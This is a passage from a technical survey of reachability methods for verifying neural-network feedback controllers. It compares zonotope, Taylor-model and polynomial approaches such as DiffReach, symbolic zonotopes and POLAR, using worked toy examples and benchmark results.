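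Converting the input to a box still loosens the bounds. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both equal s, with s in [−1, 1], so a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) always outputs 0. On the box around these states, the neuron's input appears to range from −2 to 2, and CROWN's upper line for that range gives 1 even after substituting x₁ = x₂ = s. DiffReach avoids this by simplifying the neuron's input to 0 before choosing any lines.

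DiffReach approximates the plant's motion by repeatedly substituting an approximate solution into the differential equation and integrating, which gives a polynomial in the starting state and time. It then picks a trial remainder interval. If another round of integration maps that interval into itself, the remainder is valid. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the interval and repeats the check.

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with two other methods on 128 random initial sets over ten steps. For a discrete-time neural model of the plant, CROWN applied jointly across the steps gave slightly tighter sets, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. For a quadrotor's differential equations, they compared it with immrax, a toolbox that builds natural inclusion functions automatically (*Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, 2025). immrax was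 slightly faster than DiffReach, but its sets were much looser, and numerical overflow made up to 95% of them infinite.

The quadrotor result shows an advantage of Taylor models over boxes, but it does not isolate the effect of the linear hand-over. That would require running DiffReach twice on the same closed loop, once with the linear relation and once with only an interval, and the paper does not include this experiment.

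DiffReach also scales to larger systems. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state coordinates, 100 steps took 0.20 seconds, and the position bounds were on average 1.37 times as large as those from 100,000 simulations. The bounds were looser for a ten-joint arm with 40 coordinates, where the computed range of the tip was 1.8 times the simulated width in one direction and 2.0 times in the other. With 512 splits, these ratios fell to 1.5 and 1.4. Simulation can miss extreme states, so the true excess may be smaller.

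Reachability analysis of the quadrotor with a neural controller remains difficult over long horizons. At the basic horizon, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.9 times that of the simulated sets. At five times that horizon, the computed sets became infinite in 42% of runs, and the ratio for the remaining runs was 18.6. Splitting the initial set into eight parts along the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets to 24%.

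## Sets that carry the relation through shared variables

DiffReach writes the state and the action using the same unknowns s, so terms they share can cancel. Other methods use shared variables throughout the analysis. They write the state, the action and the next state as formulas in these variables, and keep using them from one control step to the next.

### Zonotopes and their generators

A zonotope is the set of all points

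c + g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₚsₚ, with every sᵢ between −1 and 1

The vector c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are the generators. A box is a zonotope whose generators lie along the axes. A diagonal generator links coordinates. For example, the term (1, 2)s₁ describes a line segment on which the second coordinate is always twice the first.

To apply a matrix to a zonotope, a program multiplies the centre and each generator by it, which is exact. Linear plants and the weighted sums inside a network therefore add no error. Activation functions do, because they bend the set. On [−1, 1], the graph of a ReLU lies between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 0.5, so

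ReLU(z) = 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e

for some e between −1 and 1. The true e depends on z, but the analysis treats it as a new, independent variable.

In the toy loop, let x = s. The two neurons need one error variable each, and the action becomes

u = 0.5(−0.5s + 0.25 + 0.25e₁) − 0.5(0.5s + 0.25 + 0.25e₂) = −0.5s + 0.125e₁ − 0.125e₂

Since e₁ and e₂ occur nowhere else, their two terms cover the same range as a single term 0.25e. The next state is then

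x+ = s + (−0.5s + 0.25e) = 0.5s + 0.25e

which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. If the hand-over to the plant analysis renames the s in the action to t, the sum becomes s − 0.5t + 0.25e and its range grows to [−1.75, 1.75]. Reach-LP and the decoupled analysis gave the same two intervals for a lower slope of 0.5, because the parallel lines used here have that slope.

A Minkowski sum always renames variables in this way. It lists the generators of both sets side by side, here 1, −0.5 and 0.25, whose absolute values add up to 1.75. A sum with shared variables first adds the generators that belong to the same variable, so 1 and −0.5 become 0.5.

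Keeping the shared variables for several steps removes the wrapping effect when the state has two coordinates, but with one coordinate it is no better than fitting a new interval at each step. For the double integrator with a linear controller, no error variables appear and each step multiplies the generators by A − BK, so the zonotope stays exact. In contrast, boxes that kept the relation only within a step did not shrink towards zero.

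Old errors also shrink when they have their own variables. In the toy loop with x = s + ρe, the controller's feedback acts on both terms, so the old error falls to 0.5ρ. DiffReach stores the old error in a remainder interval, where it grows to 1.5ρ.

### Symbolic zonotopes

A program must keep track of which generators belong to the same variable. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri store the generators as the columns of a matrix and label each column with its variable. To add two sets, the program adds the columns with matching labels and copies the rest.

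The analysis passes the state through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, it does the following:

1. Compute the neuron's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's formulas.
2. Find the input's range, which is the centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.
3. Replace the activation function by a line plus an error term with a new symbol.

The slope in the third step minimizes the error term. For a ReLU whose input range contains zero, this is the slope of the chord. For tanh and sigmoid, it is the smaller of the function's slopes at the two ends of the range.

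As Shen and Chou describe for linear Taylor models, this single forward pass sets each neuron's line without accounting for how later layers will use the output, and the errors accumulate. CROWN's backward pass accounts for the later layers and often gives much tighter bounds for moderate extra computation. In the toy loop, the forward pass always uses a slope of 0.5, whereas Reach-LP could use a slope of 1 and obtain the exact next set.

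The plant gets the same treatment. Trapiello and colleagues give the example x+ = sin(x) − u + 0.1w, with x between 0 and 1 and a disturbance w between −1 and 1. The formulas are

- state: x = 0.5 + 0.5s₁
- action: u = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂
- sine: sin(x) = 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄
- next state: x+ = 0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅

The symbols s₂ and s₄ represent the errors from the network and the sine, and s₅ is the disturbance. The coefficient of s₁ is 0.42 − 0.2 because the state and action terms partly cancel, so the next state lies in [−0.10, 0.80]. With separate symbols for the state and the action, the interval would be [−0.50, 1.20].

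Symbols also help when the plant model takes several small steps while the controller holds its action. Suppose two steps are x₁ = −x₀ + u and x₂ = −x₁ + u. Substituting gives x₂ = x₀ for any u. If x₀ and u both lie in [−1, 1], interval calculations give [−2, 2] for x₁ and [−3, 3] for x₂, because they allow u to take a different value in the second step. With symbols, u cancels and x₂ lies in [−1, 1].

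### What reduction discards

In every control step, each neuron whose input range contains a kink in its activation function adds a symbol. The TORA network has 300 neurons, so 20 control steps could add as many as 6,000 symbols, plus those for the plant. To limit the computation, Trapiello and colleagues cap the number of symbols at q. After each plant step, they keep the symbols with the largest effect on the current set and enclose the contributions of the others using new, independent symbols.

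Reduction discards links between coordinates. Suppose an error contributes 0.1e to both the position and the speed, so it cancels in their difference. If reduction replaces it with 0.1e′ in one coordinate and 0.1e″ in the other, the error can contribute anything from −0.2 to 0.2 to the difference. This enlarges the set, much as fitting a box would, but only the small terms lose their links.

A reduction preserves the relation between state and action if the controller acts right after it, because the analysis computes the new action from the reduced state and both use the remaining symbols. A reduction between two plant steps with the same held action can weaken the relation, because the state may lose a symbol that the action still contains.

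### How symbolic zonotopes performed

Trapiello and colleagues tested the method on discrete-time versions of five competition problems, with at most 200 symbols and no splitting of the initial set. The table shows the runs with the finest plant step for each problem, and the one run that gave no answer.

| Problem | Control period (s) | Plant step (s) | Runtime (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
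| Single pendulum | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.11 | proved from 0.516 s on |
| TORA | 1 | 0.001 | 1.5 | proved |
| Unicycle | 0.2 | 0.001 | 21.4 | proved |
| Cruise control | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.44 | proved |
| Double pendulum, small initial set | 0.05 | 0.001 | 2.1 | violation proved |
| Double pendulum, larger initial set | 0.05 | 0.05 | | unknown |

The pendulum requirement starts just after 0.5 seconds, so the proof does not cover a short period at the beginning. The TORA run covers 20,000 plant steps. All of these results apply to models discretised with the forward Euler method, and the analysis does not bound the difference between these models and the original differential equations.

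The accumulated error became too large in the unsolved double-pendulum problem, but splitting the initial set into 20 parts solved it in 5.12 seconds. The final formula contains a coefficient for each symbol of the initial set, so the algorithm can find the symbol whose influence has grown most and halve its range. The coefficients of the error symbols show how much of the final set comes from approximation, so the algorithm can also stop when further splitting would not help. This works only if reduction never removes the initial symbols.

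In a separate test on a small network that models a robot arm, the algorithm's choices proved one bound in eight splits. An exhaustive search found that the minimum was seven. Only 18 of about 54,900 possible sequences of seven splits succeeded, and 336 of about 366,000 sequences of eight did.

### Curved relations: polynotopes and polynomial zonotopes

Symbolic polynotopes, the second representation in the same paper, also allow products and powers of symbols, so they can model the curvature of an activation function, which a linear formula cannot. For example, the formula (s, s²) describes an arc of a parabola, while any zonotope that contains this arc must also contain the area between the arc and the line segment joining its ends.

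For a ReLU on [−1, 1], Trapiello and colleagues use

ReLU(z) = 0.5z² + 0.5z + 0.0625 + 0.0625e

The error term is a quarter of its size in the linear version. It is provably at most three eighths of the linear version's error term whenever neither side of the input range is more than twice as long as the other.

In the toy loop, both neurons contribute the term 0.5s², and the output layer subtracts one from the other. The squares cancel because both contain the same s, leaving u = −0.5s plus an error of at most 0.0625. The next set is [−0.5625, 0.5625], compared with [−0.75, 0.75] for the linear version. After ten steps, the half-width falls to 0.003 with the quadratic version and 0.056 with the linear one, while the true value is 0.001.

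Even an exact polynomial can give loose bounds. Consider again the plant x+ = x + xu with u = −x/2 and x between 0 and 1. Writing x = 0.5 + 0.5s gives the exact formula

x+ = 0.375 + 0.25s − 0.125s²

whose range is [0, 0.5]. But bounding the terms one by one gives [0, 0.625], because s and s² then vary separately. A symbolic zonotope, which encloses s² by a new symbol, gives the same interval. The polynomial still has the advantage of passing the exact relation to the next step, and further computation can tighten its range, for instance by splitting the range of s.

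Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which have two kinds of variables. Dependent factors can appear in several terms and with any power. Independent factors each multiply a single generator, so they add a zonotope to the curved set. The errors of the neurons go into this second part. (*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a later variant.)

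For a ReLU, the parabola meets the function at both ends of the input range and is flat at the lower end. On [−1, 1] this is 0.25(z + 1)², with an error between −0.25 and 0. In the toy loop it gives a next set of [−0.625, 0.625], between the two earlier results. For sigmoid and tanh, fitting a parabola to ten sample points usually worked better than a Taylor expansion. A parabola fitted to samples is not a bound, so the program measures its error on a fine grid and uses limits on the slope to cover the gaps between grid points.

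After computing the network's output, the program has to combine it with the state. The usual Cartesian product of two polynomial zonotopes gives each set its own variables. Kochdumper and colleagues instead place the generators of both sets in the same columns. This is valid because they compute the action from the state, so both sets contain the same variables. The plant analysis can then use a polynomial relation between state and action.

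Applying a quadratic function to a set with h dependent generators produces h(h + 3)/2 generators, so 20 become 230 after one layer and 26,795 after two unless the program merges or reduces them. In deep networks, the program can approximate activation functions with parabolas in some layers and lines in others. The analysis also assigns new variables to products that involve independent factors, so it keeps only the linear effect of old errors.

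On 18 closed-loop problems with 2 to 12 state coordinates, the method proved the requirement in all but one, a problem with a small tanh network that POLAR verified in three seconds. Kochdumper and colleagues took the other tools' runtimes from published papers, so small differences in runtime mean little.

### Constrained zonotopes and exact sets

A constrained zonotope is a zonotope whose variables must also satisfy linear equations. These equations can cut off corners, so the set can be any bounded convex polytope and does not have to be symmetric.

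This lets the program handle a ReLU without error. If a neuron's input can have either sign, the program cuts the set in two where the input is zero. On one part the neuron outputs zero, and on the other it passes its input through. After the last layer, the action is a linear function of the shared variables on each part.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, proved that this gives the exact reachable set for a linear plant with a ReLU controller. Cutting the set may have introduced new variables, so they add zero columns for these to the state's generator matrix. They then apply the plant equation column by column:

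next generators = A · (state generators) + B · (action generators)

Because the number of parts can grow exponentially, Zhang and Xu also offer an approximate version that keeps a single set. It encloses the ReLU in a triangle, bounded above by the chord and below by 0 and the input z. Each neuron whose input can be positive or negative adds four variables and three equations, so the set still becomes more complex with every step unless the program reduces it.

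The triangle avoids the choice of slope that affected Reach-LP. In the toy loop, a lower slope of 0 gave x+ ≤ 0.75x + 0.25 and a slope of 1 gave x+ ≤ 0.25x + 0.25. The constrained zonotope satisfies both bounds, so its next set is exactly [−0.5, 0.5]. But finding the range of a coordinate requires solving a linear program, whereas with an ordinary zonotope it only requires adding absolute values.

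Zhang and Xu tested both versions on the double integrator, with the neural controller from Everett and colleagues' experiments and the same five steps. An error of 0 means the computed set is the same size as the exact one.

| Method | Runtime (s) | Error after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained zonotopes, exact | 1.214 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes, approximate | 0.320 | 0.8 |
| Reach-LP | 0.031 | 330 |
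| Reach-LP with splitting | 0.891 | 19 |
| Reach-SDP | 56.03 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP with splitting | 2,048.89 | 11 |

All six methods keep the relation between state and action within a control step. The approximate constrained zonotope encloses each neuron more tightly than Reach-LP and, unlike Reach-LP, carries its variables from step to step. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. The exact version was feasible because the network has only ten hidden neurons.

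For nonlinear plants, the sets are no longer exact. Zhang and Xu linearise the plant, keep the shared variables in the linear part, and enclose the remaining error in a set with its own variables. They tested this on an oscillator with a cubic term, but only for two time steps.

### Where two tools meet

Shared variables help only if every part of the analysis uses them. NNV's star sets also consist of a centre and generators, with linear constraints on the variables, and constrained zonotopes are a special case. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *NNV* that, for linear plants, the state and the action use the same variables, which preserves their relation and prevents the explosive growth they saw with ordinary polyhedra. For nonlinear plants, NNV passes the sets to CORA's zonotope-based solver, and both Schilling and colleagues and Trapiello and colleagues say that this switch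 breaks the dependencies.

A cruise-control test in the NNV paper is not an example of this, though it looks like one. With a linear plant, NNV proved safety when the car in front started at 29 to 30 metres per second. After Tran and colleagues added a small friction term, which made the plant nonlinear, the result was "unsafe". When NNV cannot prove that a nonlinear plant is safe, it reports "unsafe" only if a simulation finds an actual violation, and otherwise reports "unknown", so a loose set alone cannot explain the result. Tran and colleagues point out that they trained the controller on the linear model.

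JuliaReach joins Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network. Instead of putting a box around the set at every switch, Schilling and colleagues preserve some of the links between coordinates. In every control step, their algorithm does the following:

1. Convert the state's Taylor model to a zonotope. The linear terms become generators, and a box encloses the nonlinear terms and the remainder.
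2. Pass this zonotope through the network to get a zonotope of actions.
3. Reduce the result to two generators per action, one of which lies along an axis.
4. Convert it back to a Taylor model, which is exact for this shape. The axis-aligned generators become the remainder.
5. Combine it with the original Taylor model of the state, which the algorithm has kept.

For example, if one coordinate of the state is 1.7 − 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.6s₁², the first step keeps the two linear terms. Since s₁² lies between 0 and 1, 0.6s₁² becomes 0.3 plus an independent error of up to 0.3 in either direction. This approximation affects only the network's input, and the plant analysis continues with the original polynomial.

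The dependencies fare differently:

| Dependency | What survives |
|---|---|
| Between state coordinates, in the plant analysis | everything in the Taylor model |
| Between state coordinates, at the network's input | the linear part |
| Between several actions | the linear part, apart from what the reduction discards |
| Between state and action | nothing |

The last row follows from the fourth step, which writes the actions in new variables. Trapiello and colleagues likewise object that the conversions preserve linear dependencies, but the link between the network's input and output is lost. In the toy loop, the network analysis would return the set [−0.75, 0.75] without its connection to s, and the next set would be [−1.75, 1.75]. Schilling and colleagues' claim that their approach preserves most dependencies between control cycles is true of the state's own coordinates.

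Results on the TORA benchmark suggest that losing the dependency matters in practice. JuliaReach had to split the initial set heavily and took 2,040 seconds. Schilling and colleagues attribute this to the coarse zonotope enclosure of the network, while Kochdumper and colleagues, whose own method took 13 seconds, attribute it to the conversion from Taylor models to zonotopes. But symbolic zonotopes enclose each ReLU with the same pair of parallel lines as JuliaReach, and they solved the discretised problem without splitting, so the enclosure of the neurons is probably not the main obstacle. The comparison is imperfect because JuliaReach also bounds the error of solving the differential equation. TORA's controller also holds each action for a full second, so the feedback changes the state a lot in one step, and the analysis loses much precision when it drops the dependency.

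On the unicycle problem without splitting, JuliaReach computed a set that met the goal in three of the four coordinates and slightly missed it in the fourth. With splitting into 24 parts, it succeeded in 93 seconds. Sherlock's polynomial approach, which keeps the relation between state and action, needed no splitting but took 526 seconds.

Sherlock was slow on the unicycle because it repeats its analysis for each of the network's two outputs. It failed on two other problems with several actions, an airplane model and the double pendulum. The double-pendulum analysis stopped after the first control step, and it still diverged after seven steps when each coordinate of the initial set was divided into 30,000 pieces. JuliaReach completed all 20 steps in four seconds, although it discards the relation that Sherlock is designed to keep. The pendulum's controller updates its actions every 0.05 seconds,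 so discarding the relation loses much less per step than in TORA, and a poor polynomial fit can be worse than keeping no relation.

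## POLAR: polynomial relations from the initial state to the action

POLAR, by Huang and colleagues, passes a polynomial through the network one layer at a time, whereas Sherlock fits a polynomial to sampled inputs and outputs of the whole network. At every control step, POLAR represents both the state and the action as polynomials in the initial state, each with an interval that bounds the error.

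### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function f on a domain D consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, the remainder, such that

f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D

Lanford developed Taylor models around 1980, according to *Polynomial Inclusion Functions*. A Taylor model can use any polynomial, not just a Taylor expansion, as long as the remainder covers its error. A constant polynomial gives an ordinary interval, and a linear one gives a pair of parallel bounds, like those that DiffReach takes from CROWN.

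To add two Taylor models, a program adds the polynomials and the remainders:

(p, I) + (q, J) = (p + q, I + J)

Multiplication raises the degree, so the program sets a maximum degree k, the order. It removes all terms of higher degree from the product pq, collects them in a polynomial r, and moves the range of r into the remainder:

(p, I) · (q, J) = (pq − r, I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(r))

Here B(p) is an interval that contains the range of p on D.

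For example, suppose s lies between −1 and 1, and the program multiplies 1 + 0.1s, with a remainder of [−0.01, 0.01], by 2 − 0.1s, with no remainder, using order 1. The product of the polynomials is 2 + 0.1s − 0.01s². The program keeps 2 + 0.1s and replaces the last term by [−0.01, 0]. The first factor's remainder times the range of the second factor, [1.9, 2.1], gives [−0.021, 0.021]. The result is 2 + 0.1s with a remainder of [−0.031, 0.021], so the product lies in [1.869, 2.121]. Interval arithmetic gives [1.691, 2.331], which is two and a half times as wide, because it does not use the fact that one factor falls as the other rises.

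Taylor models still have the dependency problem of interval arithmetic, but only in the remainder. Subtracting a Taylor model from itself cancels the polynomial, but the remainder I becomes I − I, which is twice as wide as I.

### Polynomials in the initial state

Without noise or disturbances, the state at every later time is a function of the initial state x₀. So is every action, since the controller computes the action from the state. These functions usually have no formula, but POLAR encloses each one in a Taylor model whose variables are the coordinates of x₀.

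The first control step starts from the polynomial x₀, which is exact. The network analysis turns it into a Taylor model of the action, and the plant analysis combines the two into a Taylor model of the next state, which is the input to the next control step. The method never replaces the set by a box with new variables, so terms that come from the same initial state can cancel at any later step. Reach-LP allows such cancellation only within one step.

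Take again the plant x+ = x + xu with u = −x/2, where x₀ = 0.5 + 0.5s led to the exact state 0.375 + 0.25s − 0.125s² after one step. At order 2, the product rule gives the following state after the second step, with rounded coefficients:

0.305 + 0.156s − 0.109s² + [−0.039, 0.031]

The remainder replaces the terms in s³ and s⁴. For the initial state 1, where s = 1, the formula gives a range of 0.313 to 0.383 for the state after two steps, which contains the true value of 0.375. A box could only give a single range for the states reached from all initial states.

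Huang and colleagues prove this pointwise guarantee for the whole analysis. Inserting any initial state x₀ into the Taylor model for a given time yields a box that contains the true state at that time. They prove this by induction over the control steps. If the state's Taylor model is valid for each x₀ separately, so is the action's, because every operation in the network analysis preserves this property. The enclosure of the plant's motion then also preserves it.

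Wang and colleagues call this a functional over-approximation, in contrast to a range over-approximation, which encloses only the set. Writing polynomials in the initial state is still standard practice. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), for example, defines its Taylor models this way.

The drawback is the size of the polynomials. A polynomial in 12 variables has up to 91 terms at order 2 and up to 1,820 at order 4. Shen and Chou add that polynomials of varying size are poorly suited to graphics processors, so DiffReach restricts their form.

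### From whole-network fits to layer-by-layer analysis

POLAR's predecessors also gave the plant analysis a polynomial relation, but they obtained it differently. In Sherlock, Dutta and colleagues sample the current state set, run the network on the samples and fit a polynomial by least squares. They penalize large coefficients to keep the later error calculation manageable.

Fitting the polynomial to samples does not guarantee its accuracy between them, so Sherlock also has to bound the largest difference between the network and the polynomial. Computing this difference directly is too hard for existing solvers, even for tiny networks. Dutta and colleagues therefore divide the domain into boxes and approximate the polynomial on each box by a linear function, to within a chosen tolerance. They then bound the difference between the network and this piecewise linear function with a mixed-integer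 linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. In this program, those unknowns are zeros and ones that record which ReLUs are active and which box contains the state. Adding the tolerance to the resulting bound gives a valid remainder. On the larger TORA problem, this optimisation took 80% of the total 36.7 seconds.

Sherlock's optimisation depends on the network being piecewise linear. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) removes this restriction by approximating the whole network with a Bernstein polynomial built only from the network's values on a regular grid of inputs. It bounds the error using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. It divides the input box into cells, measures the error at the centre of each one, and adds an allowance for how much the error can change within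 the cell. The method works for networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations, including mixtures of them.

The number of cells limits this method. With m inputs, an input box of width w in each coordinate and an allowance of at most δ, the method needs about Lw√m/δ cells along each axis. For L = 10, w = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the total is about 20,000 cells with two inputs and 1.6 billion with four. On a problem with four state coordinates and a ReLU network, ReachNN took 7,842 seconds, while Sherlock took 33.

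A steep network also loosens the bound. In one experiment, a controller for a pendulum on a cart had a computed Lipschitz constant of 874.5, and the error became too large by the tenth control step. Huang and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on steepness, which gave a constant of 14.7 and much tighter computed sets. A proof for the second network does not apply to the first, so an engineer would have to install the second network to rely on the proof.

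Another line of work used the structure of the network. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and Alur, 2018) relied on the fact that the sigmoid solves a quadratic differential equation. If g starts at 0.5 and follows dg/dt = z · g(1 − g) for one unit of time, it ends at exactly sigmoid(z), so a neuron can be described as a small plant. The network and the plant together form a hybrid system, which switches between differential equations, and an existing reachability tool can analyse it. The conversion becomes impractical for all but very small systems.

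Its successor, Verisig 2.0, passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. It expands each activation function into a Taylor polynomial, which requires derivatives, so it handles sigmoid and tanh but not ReLU. The remainders can also grow quickly from layer to layer. POLAR also works layer by layer, but it approximates the neurons and treats the remainders differently.

### The layer loop

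POLAR starts with a Taylor model for each network input, written in terms of the initial state. For each layer, it does the following:

1. Multiply the Taylor models by the layer's weights and add the biases, which gives a Taylor model of each neuron's input.
2. Bound each of these inputs by an interval [a, b].
3. Approximate the activation function on [a, b] by a polynomial in one variable, and find a remainder that covers the error.
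4. Substitute the Taylor model of the neuron's input into this polynomial, using the sum and product rules.

After the output layer, the result is a Taylor model of the action in terms of the initial state.

The third step avoids ReachNN's sampling problem. An activation function has only one input, however many coordinates the state has, so 1,000 sample points on a line are enough, whereas ReachNN would need a grid in several dimensions. The state's dimension still matters in the fourth step, because the polynomials in the initial state have more terms as the dimension grows.

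This loop resembles the forward pass of the symbolic zonotopes, with nonlinear terms added. The main difference is that a symbolic zonotope gives each neuron's error its own variable, while a Taylor model merges all errors into one interval per coordinate.

### Choosing a polynomial for each neuron

For a smooth activation function, POLAR can use a Taylor expansion around the midpoint of [a, b]. Near zero, for example, the sigmoid is approximately 0.5 + z/4 − z³/48. A bound on the next derivative gives a bound on the error. This works best on short intervals, because longer ones need a higher-order expansion to keep the error small.

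The alternative is a Bernstein polynomial, which needs only a continuous function. For an activation function σ and order k, it is

p(z) = Σ σ(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · tⁱ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, with t = (z − a)/(b − a)

The sum runs over i from 0 to k, and C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. The factors that multiply the values of σ are nonnegative and add up to 1, so p(z) is a weighted average of k + 1 samples of σ. As z moves from a to b, the weight shifts from the first sample to the last.

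To bound the error, POLAR divides [a, b] into m equal parts and compares p with σ at the midpoint of each one. Between a midpoint and the edge of its part, p and σ can each change by at most L(b − a)/(2m), where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the activation function. The error is therefore at most the largest measured difference plus L(b − a)/m. For tanh, L is 1, so with 1,000 parts on an interval of width 1, the second term is 0.001.

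It would seem natural to pick the polynomial with the smaller error on [a, b]. Huang and colleagues give a counterexample with two approximations of the sigmoid:

- 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³, with a remainder of [−0.0000793, 0.000192]
- 0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³, with a remainder of [−0.000242, 0.000242]

Before substitution, the Taylor expansion has the smaller remainder. The neuron's input is 0.1y − 0.1y², with y between −1 and 1 and a remainder of [−0.1, 0.1]. After this input is substituted, the paper reports a remainder of [−0.0466, 0.0477] for the Taylor expansion and a smaller one, [−0.0253, 0.0253], for the other polynomial.

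The published size of this difference seems to be a mistake. Applying the product rule to the printed formulas gives about [−0.0255, 0.0257] for the Taylor expansion, so its remainder is only about 2% wider than the other one. It is still wider because the polynomial's coefficients multiply the error already in the input. Here that error is several hundred times larger than either approximation's own error, so a slightly smaller slope reduces the remainder more than a better fit does.

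POLAR therefore computes both versions, substitutes the input into each, and keeps the one with the smaller resulting remainder. This criterion is better than the fit alone, but it still depends only on the current layer and not on how later layers or the plant will use the output. In Reach-LP, the slope with the tightest output range gave the worst next state for the same reason.

### The rule for ReLU

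ReLU has no derivative at zero, so POLAR always uses a Bernstein polynomial when the input interval contains zero in its interior. The general error bound is wasteful here, and Huang and colleagues replace it with an exact one. For an interval [a, b] with a < 0 < b, the Taylor model is

ReLU(z) = p(z) − p(0)/2, with a remainder of [−p(0)/2, p(0)/2]

The rule uses two properties of p, the Bernstein polynomial of ReLU. First, p is never below ReLU, because ReLU is convex. Second, p is also convex, equals ReLU at both ends of the interval, and has a slope between 0 and 1 throughout.

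To the left of zero, ReLU is flat and p rises, so the gap between them grows. To the right, ReLU has slope 1 and p rises no faster, so the gap shrinks. The gap is therefore largest at zero, where it equals p(0), and ReLU lies between p − p(0) and p. The polynomial p − p(0)/2 is midway between these curves. The remainder is tight because ReLU touches the upper curve at a and b and the lower curve at zero.

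The remainder is tight in the sense that no smaller one is valid for this polynomial, but a different polynomial of the same degree can have a smaller remainder. On [−1, 1], for instance, the remainder at order 2 is ±0.125, twice the error of the parabola that Trapiello and colleagues use.

Fatnassi and Yamamoto (2022) use the same two curves, p and p − p(0), as upper and lower bounds in *BERN-NN*, a tool for bounding network outputs. They point out that order 1 gives the chord, so Bernstein polynomials generalise the usual linear bounds. On the interval [−6, 10], the area between the curves falls from 37.5 at order 2 to 28.1 at order 3 and 16.9 at order 8.

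For comparison, they give an area of 80 for two linear enclosures, but tighter linear enclosures exist. The chord and the parallel line through zero enclose an area of 60. The triangle from Zhang and Xu's approximate constrained zonotopes has an area of 30, less than the area enclosed by the Bernstein curves of order 2.

### The toy loop under Taylor models

In the toy loop, the initial state is x = s and both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1]. The output layer computes u = 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x), so the polynomial part of the action is 0.5(p(−x) − p(x)), where p is the Bernstein polynomial that approximates ReLU. Bernstein polynomials reproduce linear functions exactly, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so p(x) − p(−x) also equals x at every order. The polynomial part is therefore −0.5x, the true controller.

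Only the remainder depends on the order. The two neurons each contribute half of p(0)/2, so the action's remainder is ±p(0)/2. The plant adds x, which gives 0.5x plus the same remainder.

| Order | p(0) | Remainder of the action | Half-width of the next set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | ±0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | ±0.125 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.25 | ±0.125 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.188 | ±0.094 | 0.594 |
| 8 | 0.137 | ±0.068 | 0.568 |
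| 16 | 0.098 | ±0.049 | 0.549 |

The true half-width is 0.5. Raising the order from 2 to 3 brings no improvement, because p(0) happens to be the same for both. At high orders, the kink makes the remainder shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of the order, so halving it takes about four times the order.

A higher polynomial degree does not always give a tighter set in one step. In this example, Reach-LP with a lower slope of 1 gave the exact set using only linear bounds. Those bounds also form a Taylor model, −0.75x with a remainder of ±0.25, but POLAR's rule for ReLU always gives the polynomial −0.5x in this loop.

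### Symbolic remainders

The network's weights combine the remainders of one layer into those of the next. If the program encloses these remainders in a new box after each layer, the wrapping effect makes them grow, but it does not affect the polynomials.

Multiplying the matrices first and fitting a box only at the end avoids this growth, as it does for linear loops over several control steps. POLAR applies the idea inside the network. Let Wᵢ be the weight matrix of layer i, and let Qᵢ be the diagonal matrix that holds the linear coefficient of each neuron's polynomial. An error that enters the layer leaves it multiplied by QᵢWᵢ, apart from the effect of the polynomial's higher-degree terms. POLAR stores the original interval together with the product of these matrices. After layer i, the remainder has the form

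Jᵢ + QᵢWᵢJᵢ₋₁ + QᵢWᵢQᵢ₋₁Wᵢ₋₁Jᵢ₋₂ + … + QᵢWᵢ⋯Q₁W₁I

Here I is the remainder of the network's input, and each J is the error one layer adds. The program multiplies the matrices first and evaluates the intervals only after the last layer. It still has to evaluate the higher-degree terms as intervals in every layer, so their errors go into J.

This allows errors to cancel inside the network. Suppose an input error of ±0.1 reaches two neurons with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5, and the next layer adds their outputs. With intervals, the two contributions of ±0.05 add up to ±0.1. With the matrices, they cancel to zero.

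Each layer has to update the matrices of all earlier layers, so the work grows with the square of the number of layers. Huang and colleagues adapted the technique from Chen and Sankaranarayanan, who used it for the remainders of differential equations.

POLAR converts symbolic remainders to an ordinary interval at the network's output, so the plant analysis treats the action's remainder as unrelated to the state's. This is the loss described earlier for DiffReach, and it appears in the toy loop over several steps. Suppose the state is 0.5s with a remainder of ±0.25, as it is after one step at order 1. The controller would halve this error too, but the sum rule adds the action's share of ±0.125 instead of subtracting it. The ReLU approximation on [−0.75, 0.75] adds another ±0.1875, so the next state is 0.25s with a remainder of ±0.5625.

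The table gives half-widths calculated this way, next to those of the symbolic zonotopes, which keep a variable for every error.

| Step | True set | Taylor model, order 1 | Taylor model, order 2 | Symbolic zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

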